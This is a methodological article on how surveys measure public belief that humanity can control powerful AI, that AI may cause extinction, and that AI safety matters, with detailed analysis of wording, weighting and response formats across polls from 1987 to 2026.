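# Measuring what the public believes about controlling AI, human extinction and the importance of AI safety

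## The three beliefs and the survey that combined them

Survey researchers have asked the public about the dangers of artificial intelligence since at least 1987. Many of their questions concern one of three beliefs: that humanity can keep powerful AI under control, that AI may cause human extinction, and that the safety of AI matters a great deal. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (2025), Dreksler, Law and colleagues name policymakers, AI developers and civil society groups among those who can use the answers, and warn that results depend heavily on how a survey frames its questions, whom it samples and when.

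The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, asked 1,099 US adults about all three beliefs and averaged the answers into a single score. It ran the survey between May and July 2023 as a supplement to its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Respondents marked how far they agreed or disagreed with each of a series of statements, called items. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports that, among people who had an opinion, 57.2% agreed with the control item, "Humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems"; 47.9% with the extinction item, "AI is likely to cause human extinction"; and 72.4% with the safety item, "The safety of AI is one of the most important issues in the world ..."

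The figures for control and extinction are hard to reconcile because they add up to more than 100%. If the same people gave an opinion on each statement, at least 5.1% agreed with both, though sampling error could account for an overlap that small. By the same calculation (57.2 + 72.4 − 100), at least 29.6% agreed both that humanity will be able to control powerful AI and that its safety is among the most important issues in the world. Sampling error is much less likely to explain this overlap. Both percentages are minimums, and the real overlaps could be far larger.

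Some of these people may hold a coherent view. Others may have agreed with whatever statement they were shown, a tendency survey researchers call acquiescence. Either way, their answers are hard to summarize in a single score. The institute's AI Risk index averages the three items, counting confidence in human control as low perceived risk and agreement with the safety item as high perceived risk. For at least three in ten people, the two answers therefore move the score in opposite directions.

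### What each item asks people to believe

The control item is about whether humanity will be able to control AI, and the extinction item is a forecast. The safety item requires a judgement of relative importance, because calling something one of the most important issues in the world means ranking it against other issues such as war and disease.

A person can hold any one of these beliefs without the others. Someone could expect engineers to control powerful AI completely, but also expect a government or a terrorist group to use it to kill everyone. This person could consistently agree with both the control item and the extinction item. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes "doom" as a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe, including people turning AI into a weapon and advanced systems slipping beyond human control. Only the second of these requires control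 to fail. Someone else could expect control to fail but people to survive as dependants of machines that run the economy. And plenty of people could call AI safety vital because of fraud, biased software or driverless cars, without thinking of extinction.

Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, according to Axios. On an ordinary reading of "likely", anyone with that estimate should disagree with the extinction item. Yet Hinton signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. These positions are consistent, because even a 10% chance of human extinction is bad enough to make the issue a high priority.

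A person can also consistently agree with both the control item and the safety item. Someone may expect humanity to control powerful AI because people will work hard on safety, and may consider that work urgent because control depends on it. A pessimist who expects extinction whatever anyone does could disagree with both items, believing that work on AI safety is futile.

Believing that AI is likely to cause human extinction is also different from worrying about it, and even the Sentience Institute has treated the two as the same. Its *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports that 48% of people are "concerned that" AI is likely to cause human extinction, but this is the share who agreed with the extinction item, which does not mention concern. On a separate question in the supplement about how concerned people were that AI might end the human race, 52% were at least somewhat concerned.

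### Earlier questions

The polling firm Cambridge Reports asked Americans in 1987 whether computers with artificial intelligence would do more good or more harm, and 39% expected more harm. The Monmouth University Polling Institute repeated the question in a telephone poll of 1,005 adults in spring 2015. It also asked how worried people were that intelligent machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race." Sixteen per cent were very worried and 28% somewhat worried, 44% in all. The Monmouth University Polling Institute (2023) asked about this threat again a few months before the AIMS supplement, and 55% were very or somewhat worried.

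Other pollsters worded their questions differently. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a running list of such polls, includes a 2017 Morning Consult survey in which 50% agreed that AI is humanity's greatest existential threat and 31% disagreed. In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans what the long-run effect on humanity would be if machines could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports that 12% chose "extremely bad", the answer that mentioned possible human extinction, and 18% did not know.

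The surveys asked different questions, so the gap between 12% and 50% doesn't necessarily mean that Americans changed their minds between 2017 and 2018. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents had to pick the single outcome they expected. A Monmouth respondent could be somewhat worried about an outcome they thought unlikely, and a Morning Consult respondent could agree that AI is the greatest threat to humanity while thinking that all such threats are small.

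Researchers had also asked about control and importance in earlier surveys. AI Impacts lists one in which 51% believed that "humans won't be able to control AI", nearly the opposite of the statement that 57.2% accepted in the AIMS supplement. Zhang and Dafoe asked people to rate the importance of a set of problems that AI might pose for governments and societies. The Future of Humanity Institute reported, when it announced the results, that respondents rated all of them as important, which makes the ratings a weak guide to people's priorities.

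### Spring 2023 and the origin of the items

The main AIMS survey began in 2021 and was originally about the moral standing of AI. It asked mostly about sentient AI, meaning systems that can have good and bad experiences, and whether such systems would deserve respect or legal rights. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by February it had 100 million active users, according to Humanist Perspectives' *AI's Moment is Here. Let's Get it Right* (2023). OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model, on 14 March 2023.

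On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in developing AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 33,000 people eventually signed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had warned about advanced AI for two decades, thought the letter asked for far too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in *Time* on 29 March, he called for an end to all large training runs and predicted that everyone on Earth would die if anyone built a too-powerful AI under the conditions of the time. The Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement on 30 May.

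The Sentience Institute added the supplement while this was happening. Pauketat and colleagues gave it two goals: to estimate attitudes towards AI safety and awareness of near-term developments, and to estimate opinion on the moral consideration and social integration of existing AIs, especially large language models. They preregistered the study, filing a plan before they collected the data. The three items were part of a long questionnaire that also covered trust in AI companies, the minds of chatbots, mind uploading and science fiction. One purpose was to find out whether anyone else shared the experts' alarm. The Humanist Perspectives article, whose writer had assumed that concern about AI risk was still fairly fringe, called the results "a bit of a shock".

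Pauketat and colleagues credit "Yudkowsky (2023)" and a tweet by Riley Goodside, a specialist in writing prompts for language models, as inspiration for some of the risk and safety items, without specifying which. The Sentience Institute uses the same citation elsewhere for Yudkowsky's reply to the pause letter, so the *Time* article is very probably the text they meant. Its influence is easiest to see in another item from the same group, on a global ban on data centres large enough to train AI smarter than humans. The extinction item may also have come from the article, but it leaves out the condition in Yudkowsky's prediction, that somebody builds a too-powerful AI under the conditions of 2023. It also gives no date. People who thought governments would step in first could share all of Yudkowsky's fears about the technology and still disagree with the item.

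The full report dates the fieldwork from May to July 2023, while a summary by the Sentience Institute gives June to July. If the fieldwork began in May, some respondents may have answered before the Center for AI Safety put the word "extinction" into the headlines, but if it began in June, they all answered afterward.

### Later waves

The Sentience Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* page sets out a plan to repeat the main survey periodically, but the supplement was described as a one-time exercise. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports on the main wave of November and December 2024, whose nationally representative sample happened to number 1,099 again. It compares six indices from the main survey, on subjects such as moral concern for AI and the threat people see in it, but does not include the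 AI Risk index. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions a further wave in 2025 and a new supplement, but gives no results for individual items.

The 2023 percentages date from ChatGPT's first year, and no published survey is known to have repeated the three items. Later surveys that seem to continue the series use different wording.

### Reading the numbers

The three items are statements that respondents rated on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The published percentages combine everyone who chose "somewhat agree", "agree" or "strongly agree", so weak and strong agreement count the same. They also exclude people who had no opinion, which makes agreement look more common than it is among all respondents.

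They are weighted percentages as well. Any sample has too many of some people and too few of others, so analysts give each respondent a weight, a number that makes that person's answer count for more or less than one. If *w* is a respondent's weight, and *a* is 1 for someone who agrees and 0 for someone who does not, then

weighted percentage = 100 × (sum of *w* × *a*) ÷ (sum of *w*).

Pauketat and colleagues weighted their sample to match census figures for age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. In a hypothetical survey of 100 people, 20 are under 35, but 30% of the country's adults are. Each younger respondent therefore gets a weight of 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5, and each older one a weight of 70 ÷ 80 = 0.875. If 10 of the younger and 20 of the older respondents agree with a statement, the unweighted result is 30% and the weighted result is (10 × 1.5 + 20 × 0.875) ÷ 100 = 32.5%.

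Even a well-weighted sample can miss the true figure by chance. The Sentience Institute puts this margin of error at about 3 percentage points either way. The extinction item's result was 47.9%, so the true share of people with an opinion who agree could be slightly above or below half.

A composite index combines each respondent's answers to several items into one score, usually by averaging, and analysts then compare the scores. Researchers do this because any single item has quirks of wording, which they hope will partly cancel out. The method suits what psychologists call a construct, which is something abstract, such as trust, that researchers can't observe directly and so measure through several questions. It works only if all the items reflect the same construct. Pauketat and colleagues describe theirs as "perception of existential risk from AI", but only one of the index's three items,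 the one about extinction, mentions such a risk.

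## Asking whether people can control AI

Surveys use the word "control" for several different things: humanity controlling powerful AI, developers controlling the systems they build, governments controlling developers, and individuals controlling how much AI enters their own lives. People who are confident about one kind of control may not be confident about another. For example, someone may be sure that humanity will control powerful AI but feel they have no control over whether a bank uses AI to judge their loan application.

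In a survey question about controlling AI, the choice between "can", "will" and "should" matters as much as the choice of actor. A government can have the power to restrain AI companies and never use it, and many people who think it should use that power may also expect that it won't.

### Who controls what

The control item in the AIMS supplement, "Humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems", is very broad. "Humanity" includes engineers, regulators, armies and people not yet born. The survey defined "robots/AIs" for respondents as covering everything from problem-solving programs to virtual copies of human brains, but Pauketat and colleagues list no definition of "powerful AI systems". One respondent may therefore have pictured ChatGPT and another a machine far more intelligent than any person.

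Another question in the supplement was whether respondents trusted that an AI's creators "can control all current and future versions" of it. They could answer yes, no or not sure, and only 27% said yes.

Two more questions were about governments. One was whether "governments have the power to regulate the development of AI", with the same three answers. The other was how far people agreed that governments have the power to "effectively enforce" such regulations, on a seven-point scale. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, turned the three answers into numbers so that they could compare them with the seven-point items: 1 for no, 4 for not sure and 7 for yes. On that coding,

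average = 4 + 3 × (share saying yes − share saying no).

The average for governments' power to regulate was 4.84, which means that "yes" led "no" by 28 percentage points.

Other surveys are about what governments or developers should do. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 59% of Americans want strict regulation of AI because of its potential risks, while 25% prefer minimal regulation to promote innovation. In early 2023 GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, surveyed 13,350 people in the United States and ten European countries and found an "overwhelming consensus" that AI "requires careful management". People can agree with that even if they doubt that anyone can manage AI or disagree about who should. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters favoured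 a careful approach, but voters showed little agreement on who should regulate AI.

In a Pew Research Center (2025) survey, a majority of Americans said they want more control over the use of AI in their own lives. They could want more choice for reasons as ordinary as an unwanted chatbot on a customer service line. The result is poor evidence about whether they expect powerful AI to escape human control, although readers could easily infer this from a headline about Americans wanting "more control over AI".

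Pauketat and colleagues asked how far current language models had various capacities, including "controlling themselves". People's answers on self-control correlated more strongly with their answers on being rational and friendly than with those on seeking power. Many respondents seem to have understood a self-controlled AI as a well-behaved one, so if a question about "AI control" doesn't specify who is in control, people could give reassuring answers because they have a well-behaved AI in mind, not because they think humans can control it.

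### The 57% and the 27%

In the same survey, 57.2% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI, and 27% trusted creators to be able to control all versions of their AI. One of several possible causes of this 30-point gap is how the percentages were calculated. The 57.2% is a share of the people who had an opinion, while the 27% is a share of everyone, including those who answered "not sure".

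Bullock and colleagues' averages make it possible to estimate how many people were unsure. They combined the creator question with two other items into an index of trust in the AI industry. The index averaged 3.34 and the other two items 3.42 and 3.19, so the creator question must have averaged about 3 × 3.34 − 3.42 − 3.19 = 3.41. (Their table lists 4.84, which looks like a copy of the row on governments' power to regulate. If 27% said yes, the average could not exceed 4.81, even if everyone else had been unsure.) With an average of 3.41 and 27% saying yes, the formula above gives about 47% for "no" and leaves 26% for "not sure".

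Among people with an opinion, 27 ÷ (27 + 47), or a little over 36%, trusted creators to be able to control their AI. This shrinks the gap from 30 points to about 21. The estimate combines a weighted percentage with averages that may be unweighted, but the weights in this survey were so mild that they should make little difference.

The answer options could explain some of the remaining gap. Someone slightly confident could choose "somewhat agree" on the control item and be counted in the 57.2%. The creator question had no mild answer, so the same person might have chosen "not sure". The two questions on governments give a rough check, because one used each format. Their averages were almost identical, at 4.84 for yes, no or not sure and 4.79 for the seven-point scale. The wording also differed, and similar averages can come from different percentages, but the three-answer format doesn't seem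 to make people more doubtful by itself. In that format, "yes" led by 28 points on the question about governments' power to regulate and trailed by about 20 on the question about creators' control of their AI.

Much of the gap therefore probably comes from the wording of the creator question, which covers "all current and future versions" of a system. A developer who controls nine versions and loses control of the tenth doesn't meet that standard. Suppose a developer has a 95% chance of controlling each new version, and that each version is independent of the others. The chance of controlling all ten is 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60%. Someone could be nearly certain about any given version and still hesitate to answer yes. Someone could also answer no because a company that publishes a model for anyone to download can't control what people do with every modified copy, even if the model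 never does anything unexpected.

The word "trust" makes people's answers depend partly on their feelings about the companies. On a separate question, 23% trusted the creators of large language models to put safety over profits. That question is about motives, while the creator question is supposed to be about ability, yet nearly the same share of people said yes to each. The public may rate AI companies' competence and motives about equally low, but it is at least as likely that many people understood both questions as "Do you trust the creators?"

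Finally, creators are only part of humanity. If they can control every version of their systems, humanity can too, at least in the sense that some humans can. The reverse doesn't hold, because governments or rival engineers might step in where a developer fails. A person who thinks this way would agree with the control item and answer no about creators without contradicting themselves.

We can't tell from the survey how much each of these causes contributes, because the two questions differ in all of them at once. The Sentience Institute's paraphrase can make the contrast even harder to interpret. Its summary reports that 27% trust creators "to maintain control of current and future versions". This omits the word "all", which set a high standard. It also replaces "can control" with "maintain control", which makes the question sound less like one about ability and more like one about whether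 companies will do their duty.

### Likelihood and worry

Most polls since 2023 have asked how likely a loss of control is, or how much it worries people. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 US adults how likely each of five predictions about AI was to come true "at some point in the future". One was that AI will reach a level of intellect at which "humans won't be able to control it anymore". In all, 63% called this likely (25% "very likely" and 38% "somewhat likely").

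In 2023, a majority of AIMS respondents expected humanity to be able to control powerful AI. Two years later, a larger majority told Yahoo/YouGov that losing control was very or somewhat likely. Some people may have changed their minds, but the same public could have given both results in the same week. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 40% thinks humanity will probably keep control, and so can agree with the AIMS statement. The same person could reasonably choose "somewhat likely" from Yahoo/YouGov's options, which were "very likely", "somewhat likely", "not very likely" and "not likely at all".

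The lack of a time limit pushes answers in the same direction. "At some point in the future" includes the next five years and the next five thousand, and even a remote possibility becomes more likely with that much time. The AIMS statement has no date either, but it is a general claim about what humanity will be able to do, and respondents may have judged it by the AI they expected to see in their lifetimes.

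Acquiescence probably plays a part as well. A majority called each of Yahoo/YouGov's five predictions likely, although some of them fit together badly. 61% thought it likely that AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence, and 63% that it will become too intellectually advanced for humans to control, so at least 24% must have said both. It is possible to believe both, since a machine no smarter than humans might still escape their control, but it is doubtful that a quarter of Americans have reasoned this way. Majorities have also agreed both with pessimistic statements about control, here and in the older survey on AI Impacts' list, and with the optimistic AIMS statement.

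Yahoo/YouGov also left out the "not sure" option that it offered on most of its other AI questions. On the two questions just before the predictions, 17% of respondents were not sure how AI would affect their own lives and 13% were not sure how it would affect humanity. Without that option, unsure respondents had to pick an answer, so the 63% probably includes some who had no real view.

Questions about worry raise a different problem, as two polls from September 2026 show. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Less than two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and only 33% were more concerned about harm from autonomous AI agents, which carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions.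 Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12% gave no opinion.

The polls don't conflict, because Quinnipiac made people choose which danger worried them more. Someone who is very worried about both, but slightly more about misuse, is counted in the 52%. The share of Americans who worry about autonomous AI must therefore be larger than 33% if CBS News is right. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to do harm. More people did choose that answer, but a forced choice can't measure how much more worried they are. The two categories also overlap. For example, a criminal who sets an AI agent loose on a hospital's computers is using AI to do harm, and the agent may then do things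 the criminal never planned.

### Wording a question about control

A good question about control specifies who would control AI and what kind of AI they would control. People give different answers about "humanity", "governments" and "the companies that develop AI", and respondents who see only "we" or "people" will each decide for themselves who is meant. Yahoo/YouGov's prediction ties loss of control to AI becoming extremely intelligent, so there is no clear way to answer for someone who thinks companies will hand too many decisions to mediocre software and be unable to take them back. Including a date also helps show whether people who disagree have different beliefs about AI or are thinking of different time periods.

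Researchers need separate questions about whether companies can control AI and whether they will. One question could be whether, in 2035, the companies that develop the most capable AI systems will be able to shut down a system that ignores its instructions. Another could be whether they would do so if it cost them a great deal of money. Someone who answers yes to the first and no to the second trusts the companies' engineering but not their business decisions. A single question about whether companies will "keep AI under control" would hide that difference.

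The surveys above support this advice only indirectly, since they compare questions that differ in several ways. A split-ballot experiment tests it directly. The pollster randomly divides the sample and gives each part a different wording. The groups are alike apart from chance, so a large difference in their answers must come from the wording. YouGov compared three ways of asking about a pause in AI development. The Yahoo/YouGov poll included a similar experiment about the demolition of the East Wing of the White House. Half the sample saw a plain question, and the other half also read a statement by President Trump that the building would be "more beautiful than ever". Approval was 26% in both halves, and disapproval was 57% without the statement and 59% with it, so the statement made no measurable difference.

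The same method could separate the causes of the gap between the 57% and the 27%. A pollster could write four versions of the question, with either humanity or an AI's creators as the actor, and either "powerful AI systems" or "all current and future versions" as what the actor controls. Every version would have the same answer options, and none would mention trust. With about 1,100 respondents, 275 people would see each version and 550 would see each actor. The difference between the two actors would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. If the actor accounts for most of the 21 points that remain after the arithmetic, an experiment no larger than the AIMS supplement would be enough to show it.

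## Asking whether AI may cause human extinction

Polls give very different impressions of how many Americans take seriously the possibility that AI will cause human extinction. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, estimated that 4% considered AI the most likely cause of human extinction. They ran their poll in April 2023 for the think tank Rethink Priorities. At about the same time, 46% told YouGov they were concerned that AI would end the human race. Both results could be right, because people who think nuclear war is the greater danger can still be concerned about AI. Other surveys have asked whether extinction is likely, what its probability is in per cent, or, without mentioning AI, what might wipe out humanity.

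### Agreement and concern

The same people answered two kinds of extinction question in the AIMS supplement. On the extinction item, 47.9% of those who had an opinion agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. The other question, copied from YouGov, was how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", with answers from "very concerned" to "not at all concerned" and a "not sure" option. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that 51.5% were very or somewhat concerned, 5.5 points more than in YouGov's own poll.

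They had too little detail about YouGov's results to test whether chance could explain the difference. If YouGov's sample was about as large as theirs, the margin of error on the difference would be a little over 4 percentage points, or somewhat more after weighting. Chance alone could therefore explain the difference, but this is not very likely.

YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults the same question in November, and 43% were concerned: 18% very and 25% somewhat. Another 24% were not very concerned, 23% were not at all concerned, and 11% were not sure. Leaving out the unsure would raise the 43% to only 48%. The AIMS figure is thus higher than YouGov's figures from both before and after it. Americans may also have become more alarmed between April and the summer, when experts' warnings about extinction were in the news. But unless their concern fell again within a few months, at least part of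 the difference probably comes from the surveys themselves, such as how respondents were recruited or which questions came just before.

A bigger problem is that "concerned" is ambiguous. Elsey and Moss point out that people could take the question to be about how probable extinction is, how bad it would be, how anxious they feel about it, or some mixture. People can be concerned about an outcome they think unlikely, and someone who expects AI to wipe out humanity in a thousand years may not be concerned. The share who are concerned could therefore be higher or lower than the share who think extinction likely, and we can't tell which from a poll that asks only about concern.

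To separate these meanings, Elsey and Moss asked one question about likelihood and another about how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. They estimated that 72% of US adults worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. The worry question covered every kind of harm, including lost jobs, so daily worry about extinction was probably rarer. People who expected AI to do more harm than good were especially likely to worry. Worry was less strongly linked to the belief that AI might cause extinction within 50 years. Apparently, many Americans who tell pollsters they are concerned about human extinction don't think about it much in daily life.

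Answers to the concern question also depend on whether it names AI. In 2026 YouGov asked how concerned people were that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, and 41% were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about AI doing so in September 2026. The broader question seems to have found less concern, even though anyone concerned about AI ending humanity should also be concerned about a technology doing so. The two polls were separate, but a likely reason for the difference is that the word "AI" reminds people of a specific danger they have heard about, while "a technology" leaves them to think of one themselves.

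### "Likely", with and without a deadline

In its April 2023 poll, YouGov also asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction. According to Elsey and Moss, 17% answered "very likely" and 27% "somewhat likely". The total of 44% is close to the 47.9% who agreed with the AIMS extinction item. Neither question specified a time frame for extinction.

Elsey and Moss suspected that some people were thinking of the very distant future, so they asked about the next 10 years and the next 50 years. They recruited 2,444 US adults through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, and used a statistical model to estimate how the whole adult population would have answered. They estimated that 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% thought so for 50 years. For both periods, the most common answer was "not at all likely".

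A deadline can make this much difference even to people with perfectly consistent views. Suppose someone thinks that AI has a 0.4% chance of causing extinction in any given year, provided humanity has survived until then. The chance that it happens within *n* years is

1 − 0.996^*n*,

or about 4% over 10 years, 18% over 50 years and 87% over 500 years. This person could say that extinction is "not at all likely" within ten years and also agree with the AIMS statement that AI is likely to cause it.

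The answer options probably widened the gap. Elsey and Moss let people say that extinction was only slightly likely, and those people don't count towards the 9% or the 22%. Someone with the same view might have told YouGov that extinction was "somewhat likely", which sounds nearly as mild but counts towards the 44%. Because the surveys differed in both deadline and answer options, the results don't show how much each contributed to the gap.

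People may also hide what they think, some to avoid seeming unhinged for predicting the end of the world and others to avoid seeming naive for dismissing it. Elsey and Moss asked people to guess how many other Americans thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely, since there is little embarrassment in reporting someone else's opinion. The average guess was 18% and the median, or middle, guess was 13%, both above the 9% who said they thought so themselves. This might mean that some people kept their fears quiet, but people could just as easily have overestimated how worried others were, especially in a month when AI was constantly in the news.

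Asking whether extinction is "likely" can also produce a low figure, even when the question sets no obvious deadline. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026 in which 27% said human extinction from AI was likely. That is far below YouGov's 44% from three years earlier, even though concern about AI had grown since. The poll covered only registered voters, and small differences in wording or answer options could matter as much here as in 2023. The title understates the result by saying that AI "could" end humanity, since anyone who puts the chance at 1% thinks that it could, but few of them would call it likely.

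### Asking for a number

Pollsters can avoid the vagueness of "likely" by asking for a probability. In a second poll, reported in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, Elsey and Moss (2023) asked 2,407 US adults on 2 and 3 June 2023 for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean answer was 26%, the median was 15%, and the most common answer was about 1%. An estimated 13% of Americans would say there was no chance. The poll also found majority support for making extinction risk a global priority.

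These figures differ so much because most answers are low but a minority are very high. Ten invented answers reproduce the pattern: 0, 1, 1, 1, 10, 20, 30, 50, 60 and 87%. The average is 26%, the median is 15% (halfway between the fifth and sixth answers), and the most common answer is 1%. If the highest answer fell from 87% to 37%, the average would fall to 21% and the median would stay the same.

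Reporting that Americans on average see a 26% chance of extinction would be accurate, but it would mislead many readers into thinking that a typical American gives that estimate. Elsey and Moss recommend publishing the full distribution of answers. They also warn that people who answer in percentages may not understand exactly what those percentages imply.

The numerical answers help explain the verbal ones. If the yearly risk is constant, a 15% chance of extinction by 2100 is about a 2% chance over the next ten years. Someone who gave the median answer in June could therefore easily have chosen "not at all likely" for the ten-year question in April. Elsey and Moss report that 66% of people had given that answer, probably for the ten-year version. Only 13% chose a probability of zero in June, so many people seem to use "not at all likely" to mean a small chance rather than none.

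The AIMS result is harder to reconcile with these numbers. Half the public put the probability at about 15% or less, while nearly half of the AIMS respondents with an opinion agreed that extinction was likely. If the two samples held the same views, and the people with the highest estimates were the ones who agreed, then some people with estimates of only 16% or so must have agreed, though few people would call a 16% chance "likely". The AIMS item has no deadline, which explains some of the discrepancy, and leaving out people with no opinion explains a little more. Acquiescence could well explain much of the rest, because people who are asked for a percentage have no statement to agree with.

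### Sliders and reference points

Asking for a number introduces its own biases, some of which come from how people enter it. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 396 US registered voters and 118 AI researchers about 18 possible harms from AI. For one question, respondents estimated how likely it was that "in the next decade or two AI leads to human extinction" by moving a slider that started at 0% and went up to 100% in steps of one percentage point.

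Someone who leaves such a slider alone may be sure that there is no risk, or may simply be in a hurry. The survey records both as 0% unless the software makes people move the slider before they continue. The starting point can also affect people who answer carefully, because the first number people see tends to pull their own estimate towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A slider that starts at 0 could make estimates too low, and one that starts in the middle could make them too high. The slider also moves in one-point steps, so someone who believes the chance is 1 in 1,000 must choose between 0% and 1%, which is ten times what they believe.

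It is unclear how much using a slider affects people's answers. *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, a pilot study in which people predicted the results of research in development economics, randomly assigned them to type a number or use a slider. It also varied the ends of the slider and the reference values that people saw. These changes generally had little effect on the forecasts. But estimates of the chance of extinction may be less stable, because almost nobody has practice in making them, while predicting the result of an economics experiment is a fairly ordinary task.

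In the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, respondents used a second slider to rate how great the impact of each harm would be, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". This was a clear advantage over a question about concern, which would have combined likelihood and impact into one answer. Both voters and researchers rated existential dangers, which included the collapse of civilization as well as extinction, as less likely than economic or ethical harms but as having more impact. Voters thought the existential dangers were more likely than researchers did.

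The strongest evidence that the format affects people's estimates comes from a public survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran to accompany the long-run forecasting tournament presented in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. When 912 college graduates gave their answers as percentages, the median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, and the median for extinction caused by AI was 2%. These were in the same range as the tournament's results, where the median for extinction caused by AI was 3% among experts on the subject and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

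The institute then asked people from the same sample again, but first showed them ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. People then completed the phrase "1 in X" for each risk. The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5%, which is 1 in 20, to 1 in 15 million. The median for AI causing extinction by 2100 fell from 1 in 50 to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower and less likely than a random newborn becoming president.

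The follow-up made two changes: it showed people examples of very low probabilities, and it asked them to answer in odds rather than percentages. Either change could have lowered their estimates. People mostly see odds such as "1 in a million" used for lotteries and freak accidents, while percentages usually describe events with a decent chance of happening, such as rain or an election victory. A further experiment could separate the two effects by showing the same examples as percentages, or by asking for odds after showing only examples of common events.

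The estimate of 1 in 30 million isn't necessarily the public's true one just because people had more help in reaching it. Many of them probably believed something like "possible, but extremely unlikely", which is too vague to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a billion. When they had to give a number, they chose one that looked small next to the numbers in front of them. The most common answer in Elsey and Moss's June poll, 1%, may also have meant "hardly any chance" rather than 1 in 100.

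The difference matters to anyone using these results to make policy. A 2% chance of losing all eight billion people on Earth means an expected 160 million deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270. An employee of the institute, commenting on the announcement, expected the change of format to affect superforecasters less because they are more used to working with probabilities. The follow-up covered only the public, so it didn't test this.

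### Choosing a cause or naming one

Some surveys ask people to compare AI with other threats to humanity. In their April 2023 poll, Elsey and Moss asked respondents to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list. Nuclear war came first with 42%, followed by climate change. A pandemic got 8% and AI 4%, the lowest share of the five specific causes.

The result is weak evidence of how dangerous people think AI is. A person who gives nuclear war a 31% chance of ending humanity and AI a 30% chance will choose nuclear war, and so will a person who gives them 1% and 0%. In the same poll, 22% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years. Even if that 22% included everyone who chose AI from the list, the remaining 18% of Americans thought it at least moderately likely but chose something else.

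AI's share is higher when people can choose more than one cause. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 US adult citizens in August 2025 to select up to three causes they thought most likely to lead to human extinction. Nuclear war again came first, with 55%, and 16% chose "robots / artificial intelligence". The shares for all the causes add up to 208%. Since 10% answered "don't know", the others chose about 2.3 causes each on average (208 ÷ 90). AI's share was four times as large as in Elsey and Moss's poll, but it again ranked behind nuclear war, climate change, a pandemic and an asteroid. Most of the increase could come from the extra choices.

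A list of dangers also suggests answers to respondents. In YouGov's poll, 3% chose a zombie apocalypse and 2% an alien invasion, and probably not all of them would have thought of these on their own. To find out which dangers people think of without a list, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain in the summer of 2024 to write down the three things most likely to lead to human extinction in the next 100 years. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked the sorting by hand.

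An estimated 9% of British adults mentioned AI in their answers, while 58% mentioned climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics, and 25% cosmic events such as asteroids. Rethink Priorities compared these results with a 2023 YouGov poll that let people choose up to three causes from a list. In that poll, 17% chose AI and 38% chose climate change.

Nearly everyone filled in all three blanks, while YouGov's respondents seem to have chosen about two causes each. Most causes should therefore have come up more often in the blank-space survey, as climate change did, but AI came up about half as often. The share naming nuclear weapons also fell, from 55% to 42%, though many people wrote only "war", and 75% mentioned war or weapons of mass destruction of some kind.

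Rethink Priorities suggests two explanations for the drop. People may not think of AI until they see it on a list, or they may think of it but worry that writing it down would look silly, in which case a list makes it seem an acceptable answer. The rules for sorting answers may also have played a small part. "Technology" went into its own category unless the answer mentioned AI or robots, and "war" went into another, even if the respondent had AI weapons in mind.

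### Two polls from September 2026

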